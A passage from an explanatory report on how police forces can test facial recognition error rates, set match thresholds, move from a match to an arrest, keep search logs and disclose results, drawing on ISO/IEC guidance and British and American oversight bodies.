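To measure its FPIR, a force has to search for people it knows are not enrolled. ISO/IEC requires every test of a search system to include such people, tested under the same conditions as enrolled people. The standard excludes people whose enrolment failed, since their faces or photographs may be unusual.

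A force could recruit volunteers and check their names and fingerprints to confirm they have no custody record. It could then film them with ordinary shop cameras and mix their images into the normal queue of searches. If the staff don't know which images are tests, the exercise also shows how often reviewers accept a false match. The force must identify the test images to staff before anyone acts on a result.

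A cheaper method uses people who are already enrolled. The tester copies the database, removes every photograph of one person, searches for that person, and repeats this with the next. ISO/IEC calls this the jack-knife approach. The searches can use realistic photographs, such as street images from solved cases. But duplicate records under other names can distort the result, and people with custody records may differ in age and sex from the other people police search for.

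The false match rate can be above zero even if a test produces no false matches. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false matches in n independent searches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 searches without a false match show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is 1% or less.

The National Physical Laboratory had no false positives in 3,914 non-mated searches with Cognitec's algorithm at a threshold of 0.90. By this rule, the FPIR could still be as high as one in 1,300. An operator running 25,000 non-mated searches a month could then get false matches in up to 19 of them, even with a database as small as the one in the test.

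The rule assumes independent searches, but these used about ten photographs of each volunteer. If all the photographs of a volunteer always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 401 trials, and the limit would be 0.75%. For the 60 Black women it would be 5%. The true limits lie between these figures and those that assume independence, so a test needs many different people from each group, because extra photographs of the same people add less information.

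The more errors a test records, the more precisely the tester can estimate the error rate. According to ISO/IEC, 11 errors are enough to get within 50% of the true rate with 90% confidence, while getting within 10% takes 260. The force should repeat the test whenever it changes the software or the database grows substantially.

### Setting a threshold from a limit on false matches

An operator can choose a threshold by first deciding how many false matches it will accept. Suppose the force in the example wants no more than 40 a year. About 18,700 of its searches are for people who are not enrolled, so the FPIR must be no higher than 40/18,700, or 0.21%.

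The force has 3,000 test searches for people who are not enrolled. It sorts them by the score of the top candidate. At an FPIR of 0.21%, about six of the 3,000 should reach the threshold, so the force could set it between the sixth and seventh highest scores. But an estimate based on six errors is rough, and the long-run average could be from 16 to 74 false matches a year. To be 95% confident that this average is no more than 40, the force should set a stricter threshold that only two of the test searches reach.

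The limit should depend on what happens after a match. If there are 40 false matches a year and reviewers accept 30% of them, the police get 12 false leads. If later checks clear 95% of those people, the police will wrongly act against someone about once every 20 months. A force that considers this too frequent can lower the limit or improve the checks.

The force also has to decide whether the limit applies to the average search or to every group. In the laboratory's test, Cognitec's overall FPIR was 2.7%, but its rate for Black women was 9.9%. A threshold that keeps the worst-affected group within the limit also keeps every other group within it, although the system will then miss more people in every group.

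The main objection to any stricter threshold is that it lets offenders go. This is a serious objection, and the force can answer it only by counting both kinds of error. The next table continues the example with invented TPIRs for two stricter settings:

| FPIR | TPIR | Right people found | Enrolled people missed | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1,013 | 253 | 187 | 84% |
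| 0.2% | 74% | 937 | 329 | 37 | 96% |
| 0.05% | 62% | 785 | 481 | 9 | 99% |

Moving from the first setting to the second avoids 150 false matches and loses 76 correct ones. Moving from the second to the third avoids only 28 more and loses another 152. Many people would accept the first change but not the second. A force may also reasonably accept more false leads in a murder inquiry than in a shoplifting case. The force should set the threshold for each type of crime in advance, because an investigator who lowers it after an empty result will eventually get a name from almost any search.

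### From a match to an arrest

The police inspectorate's November 2026 report on British searches shows why forces need a fixed procedure. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence rather than evidence. Others acted on possible matches without enough further enquiries, and in a few cases this led to inappropriate action.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that adding a human check is not enough without clear, detailed protocols. The wrongful arrests and lineup experiments described earlier suggest this order:

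| Step | Evidence needed to continue | What police may then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the image | One sufficiently clear face, and a recorded reason to search | Run the search |
| 2. Search | A score at or above the threshold | Send the candidate to reviewers |
| 3. Review | Two trained people, working separately, find nothing that rules the candidate out | Treat the name as a lead |
| 4. Try to clear the person | Nothing in custody, travel or work records, height, scars or tattoos rules the person out | Look for evidence of involvement |
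| 5. Corroborate | Evidence that links the person to the crime and does not depend on appearance | Hold a lineup or apply for a warrant |
| 6. Apply for a warrant | A judge approves after seeing the search details and everything that counts against the match | Arrest |
| 7. Check again | Fingerprints, documents and any alibi, within hours of the arrest | Charge or release, and record the outcome |

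At step 3, reviewers should not see the score, the rank or the candidate's criminal record until they have recorded their decision. Even excellent reviewers can supply only a lead. Participants in the 2018 study of expert examiners had three months to judge 20 pairs of photographs. The National Academies note that only 7 of the 57 forensic examiners judged every pair correctly.

Step 4 comes before step 5 because clearing an innocent person is often quicker than building a case. Sometimes the quickest way is to ask where the person was, although this also warns a guilty person. The National Academies suggest that one identified individual should be responsible for every significant decision based on a match. That individual could refuse to advance a case until somebody has done these checks.

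The sequence would remove nearly all of the false matches in the example. Suppose reviewers accept 70% of the right people and 30% of the strangers, which leaves 709 right people and 56 strangers. If police then find independent evidence against 60% of those right people and 2% of those strangers, 425 right people and one stranger remain. The other 284 right people whom the reviewers accepted stay in the inquiry, but police cannot arrest them without more evidence.

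An officer who stops somebody after a live alert can shorten the sequence, because checking a document or a fingerprint takes minutes. The National Academies recommend that shop staff likewise check a customer's identity document before removing the person as a known shoplifter. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid lacked good safeguards. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its staff confronted customers after false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

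### Logs, disclosure and redress

None of this is possible without a log of every search, including those that return nobody. ISO/IEC warns that some commercial software records nothing unless it finds a match, which hides the misses. The log should contain:

- the original image and any edited version
- who ran the search, and why
- the software version, the threshold and the date of the database
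- every candidate returned, with scores
- each reviewer's decision and the final outcome

An auditor can later use the scores to calculate what results a different threshold would have produced. The log also holds information about innocent people, so a force should restrict access to it and delete names once nobody can still need them for a trial or appeal. The force can keep the scores for its statistics because, as ISO/IEC notes, a score does not identify anyone unless it is linked to an identity.

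The National Academies want police to tell people when face recognition helped identify them. Police should do this even if the prosecution never mentions the match in court, because a defendant who does not know about the search cannot challenge it. The defence should receive the log entry, including the other candidates, without having to ask for it.

Correcting a false match is hard because the error may have spread to several files. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes a case that did not involve a face search, in which wrong records led officers to detain people for extra checks after the Home Office replaced a border information system in October 2024.

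Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. The new system let only the owner of the original data correct a record and had no dedicated way to report errors. In ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. Staff also had instructions to leave personal information out of error reports, which made it virtually impossible to say whose record was wrong. Border officers did not get a temporary reporting system until October 2025.

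A police force can avoid this by giving one team the power to correct a false match everywhere and to notify every agency that received it. The team should keep a note of the original error, as ISO/IEC recommends for test records, so that auditors can still count it. It also has to delete any custody photograph from the wrongful arrest, because a photograph left on file exposes the person to more false matches in future searches. In Britain, the inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted.

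Compensation now depends largely on whether the victim of a false match can sue. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face, and it took two years to clear his name. A fixed payment for each day in custody, plus lost earnings and legal costs, would reach people who cannot afford a lawsuit. It would also give police a financial reason to check matches quickly. Victims should still be able to sue for more, because the daily rate would not cover losses such as a home.

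### Cost, secrecy and unresolved cases

Police forces may object that this work takes officers away from solving crimes. A search takes a fraction of a second, but recruiting volunteers and following up old matches takes much longer. Forces that share a database can share one test of the algorithm, as British forces already do, and each would then need only a smaller check with its own images. Smaller forces could also pool their audits.

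The need for secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosure. Publishing a list of disguises that defeat the software might help offenders, but knowing that the threshold is 0.80 would help them little. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of 0.6 for live cameras, so refusing to disclose the national database's threshold is hard to justify on security grounds. Developers may want to protect trade secrets, but an operator can report error rates without revealing how the algorithm works.

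The hardest problem is that many cases are never solved. In the example, 500 matches are unresolved, so the follow-up alone can only place precision between 51% and 93%. Suppose auditors take a random 100 of the 500 and find that 70 are right and 12 are wrong, but cannot settle the other 18. Precision across all the matches is then 80% if those 18 are all wrong and 88% if they are all right, before allowing for sampling error. The audit removes most of the doubt even though it leaves nearly one case in five unsettled, and it would take perhaps 1,000 hours at ten hours per match.

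### What British and American bodies publish

British reporting is best for live cameras. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%. Laboratory tests are also well reported. The National Physical Laboratory followed ISO/IEC's standard in its Cognitec test, and National Physical Laboratory (2026) gives the true-positive and false-positive identification rates (TPIR and FPIR) of another live system, Corsight Apollo 4. Figures on what happens after a police database search are much poorer.

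| Source | What the figures show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, live cameras | Threshold, faces scanned, true and false alerts, arrests | Listed people whom the cameras missed |
| British police, database searches | Searches, share with a possible match, laboratory results by group | Threshold, matches confirmed and refuted |
| NIST | Error rates of many algorithms on the same photographs | What happens in police searches |
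| New York police | 2,878 arrests in five years | How many searches and wrongful arrests there were |

Publishing test results late also limits their usefulness. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that it had not been told about the bias in the national database's algorithm. It learned of the bias only in late November 2025, some 20 months after the laboratory first warned the Home Office. A duty to report such findings within a fixed time could have prevented that delay.

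In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint on behalf of the officials who oversee local police forces. They wrote that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". That assessment may be too generous, since forces that do not record false matches would have little evidence of harm to find. They called for independent assessment before police use a system and continuing oversight afterwards.

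In August 2026 the regulator was still pressing police forces to follow its recommendations on face recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). In November the inspectorate found problems including missing logs and weak follow-up, which suggests that many forces had not yet put basic measures in place.

The United States has the best-known public testing programme, run by NIST, but no national count of police searches. Much of the pressure for disclosure came in 2024 from bodies that could only advise. Biometric Update's *US AI advisory wants more disclosure on facial recognition use* describes a federal advisory committee's proposals for more openness by federal police and for performance tests before they adopt any AI system. Biometric Update's *Federal law enforcement must now conduct transparent standardized AI field testing*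 reports on a field-testing plan that one of the committee's subcommittees approved. The subcommittee's chair, Jane Bambauer, described the plan as an early version. A civil rights report covered in Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights* asked agencies to publish their policies, though only case records can show whether officers followed those policies after a match. The National Academies suggest that their list of questions could become the basis for a law requiring disclosure.
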